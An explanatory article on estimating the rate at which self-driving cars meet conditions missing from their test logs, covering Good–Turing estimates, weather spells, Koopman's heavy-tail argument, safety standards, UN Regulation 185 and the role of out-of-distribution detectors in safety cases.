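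Chance alone could easily have made the count 8 or 16. If it varies like a Poisson count, a 95% interval runs from about 6 to 21, or from one new type in 1,600 hours to one in 480. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much looser. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which gives a typical error of 0.008 for 10,000 hours, more than six times the estimate.

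The number of unseen conditions is harder to estimate than the chance of meeting one. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* demonstrates this with 100 random draws from 1,000 equally likely numbers, repeated five times. The estimated chance of drawing a new number was always within 0.07 of the true value of about 0.9, but estimates of how many numbers existed ranged from 575 to 2,450. A safety engineer should therefore be wary of any claim about how many conditions remain undiscovered.

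### What counts as a new type

The formula depends on someone recognising a new type as new. If the logging software labels smog as fog, smog isn't counted as a separate type. Suppose 36 types occurred once, but the software labelled 24 of them as familiar types. The true rate would be one new type in about 280 hours, but the rate calculated from the log would still be one in 830.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studied this with wearable motion sensors. It measured the share of use that falls in states with fewer than a minimum number of examples. Dividing 14 activities into 78 states by sensor angle and movement intensity raised this share. With still finer states, about 95% of the data belonged to states with fewer than five examples. These results were calculated from observed frequencies, which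 give a state that never occurred a probability of zero, so the 95% includes rare states in the log but no unseen ones.

Weather has the same problem. If engineers log only "rain", "snow" and "fog", they may soon stop finding new types. If they also split each type by visibility, time of day and kind of road, 600 combinations might occur once, and the estimate rises to one new combination every 17 hours. A sensible rule is to split a type wherever the car's performance or its proper response changes.

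### Weather that comes in spells

Good–Turing also assumes independent observations, but an hour of smog usually follows another hour of smog. Suppose the 10,000 hours consist of 400 spells of weather that last 25 hours each, and 12 types occurred in only one spell. Every type was therefore observed for at least 25 hours, so f₁ is zero and the formula estimates a zero probability of encountering a new type.

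Counting spells instead gives 12/400, so about 3% of future spells should be new. A new one would begin about every 830 hours, as in the original example, but would last 25 hours, so the car would spend about 3% of its driving time in conditions missing from the log.

Pananjady and colleagues prove that collecting more data does not always remove this bias. In their example, there are far more states than observations, and the process usually stays in its current state. If it has a 1% chance of drawing its state afresh at each step, the Good–Turing estimate is at most 1% on average, although unseen states hold at least 75% of the probability. Their correction removes each observation in turn, along with a window of its neighbours, and checks whether the removed observation's type appears in the remaining data. The window must be longer than a typical spell in one state.

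Seasons and places are a bigger obstacle. Ten cars that each drive ten hours a day collect 10,000 hours in 100 days. If those days fall in summer, the log contains no information about winter smog, whichever window is used. The estimate applies only to more driving of the same kind, so a fleet that moves to a city with coal heating has to start a new log.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, the quantitative example in ISO 21448 uses a Poisson distribution to work out how far a car with automatic emergency braking must drive before release. If a dangerous event happens on average once in a distance B, the chance of driving a distance d without one is exp(−d/B). This falls to 5% when d is 3B, so a limit of one event per 100 million miles requires about 300 million miles without an event. The calculation assumes that events are independent and happen at a constant rate, so a fleet that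 did all its miles in clean air could meet the target and still fail in the first week of smog. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the mileage and found none that could fully replace road testing.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Even a perfectly random test drive may be too short. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. The final row of the table is derived from his numbers.

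| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds the fleet has met | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those kinds | Very long | 1.01 million miles |
| Kinds met exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |

The fleet meets about 1,000 surprises in both worlds, but the number of kinds it meets exactly once differs. In the world with 100,000 kinds, the Good–Turing estimate is 990 new kinds per billion miles, or about one every 1.01 million miles, which correctly indicates that the repairs have hardly helped.

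Whether surprises on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that test-driving cars and fixing each failure might never make them safe enough if the distribution is heavy-tailed, and that cars need a way to detect a surprise.

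In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, the safety engineer Squair (2018) took up the argument on a mailing list, pointing out that very rare events start to show up once a company puts many more cars on the road. At a rate of 0.0012 new types per hour, 1,000 cars would together meet a new type about every 50 minutes if their hours were independent.

A larger fleet also discovers problems sooner. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how a company might therefore argue that it will notice near misses and fix their causes before a similar case does harm. The argument weakens if many cars meet the same case at once, as can happen with smog, which can cover a whole city on one morning.

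In 2026 the industry relies mainly on human help to deal with unseen conditions. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis depend on remote assistants for situations they cannot handle. The car has to detect when it needs help, which he calls far from a solved problem, and the company needs enough assistants for a surge of requests. He also doubts that every repair works, citing a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

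For visibility, the tail may be less heavy than a list of named conditions suggests, because a car that adjusts its speed to the measured visibility responds the same way to smog, smoke, dust and fog. This would not help with a surprise that leaves the view clear, such as an unfamiliar hand signal.

### Rules on leaving the operational design domain

ISO 21448 gives leaving the ODD as an example of an event that can lead to hazardous behaviour and requires the driver to respond. Another standard, UL 4600, deals with the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Koopman told a US House subcommittee that he is the standard's primary author (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). According to Madala and Do, UL 4600 recommends feedback loops to track unknowns, so that engineers can change the design as they learn.

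UN Regulation No. 185, the June 2026 regulation on driverless systems, also relies on a safety case. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in March the co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said it depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the parallel global technical regulation sets no single performance threshold. Countries may adopt that regulation into their own law.

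This approach leaves much of the argument about ODD exits to the manufacturer. If a company defined its ODD by cause, for example by excluding fog, its car might continue through smog. If it instead required at least 200 m of visibility, smog that cut visibility to 150 m would count as an exit even if nobody had listed smog. The car would still need a way to measure visibility that works in smog.

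The drafting group has left a common taxonomy for describing ODDs to future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Without a common taxonomy, one manufacturer can classify smog as fog while another omits it. The accompanying guidance document covers ODDs, but the UN working party was still reviewing revisions to it in September 2026.

The European Commission uses a quantitative risk target, which the safety firm exida welcomes in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024). The firm points out that ISO 21448 describes quantitative methods only in an informative annex. A numerical target would make safety cases easier to compare, but an average over all driving can hide a high risk during a few days of smog. In the United States, NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's supervised driving system warns of poor visibility early enough.

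### What a detector can add to a safety case

Hodge and colleagues see uses for OOD detection throughout development. Before training, engineers can use it to look for parts of the ODD that the data do not cover. During verification, it can reveal where the model has learned too little, and its results can be part of the release criteria. On the road, it can trigger a fallback and show that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds, which may mean retraining the model and revising the case.

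Besides conditions outside the ODD and conditions missing from the training data, they describe cases where the model fails to learn something in its training data, such as a particular traffic sign. A novelty detector is poorly suited to finding these cases. If the model fails to learn smog in this way, the detector classifies the smog as familiar, so the car needs a monitor that predicts the model's errors.

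Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a detector's requirements as measurable rates. A safety case could include the claim, for example, that the detector flags 95% of images with visibility below 150 m and at most 0.1% of clear ones. Engineers can test that claim on labelled images, but they have no such test for a claim that the detector flags every unforeseen condition.

Developers could estimate how often a detector flags unseen conditions by treating listed conditions as unseen. They would fit the detector without fog data, test it on fog, and repeat this for snow, smoke and dust. If it flagged nine in ten of these conditions and the car entered a new condition every 830 hours, the car would enter an unflagged one about every 8,300 hours.

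That figure would probably be too optimistic. Engineers tend to list conditions that produce strange images, because they notice those images or review them after the detector flags them. Conditions still unlisted after years of driving are more likely to look ordinary to engineers and to go unflagged by the detector.
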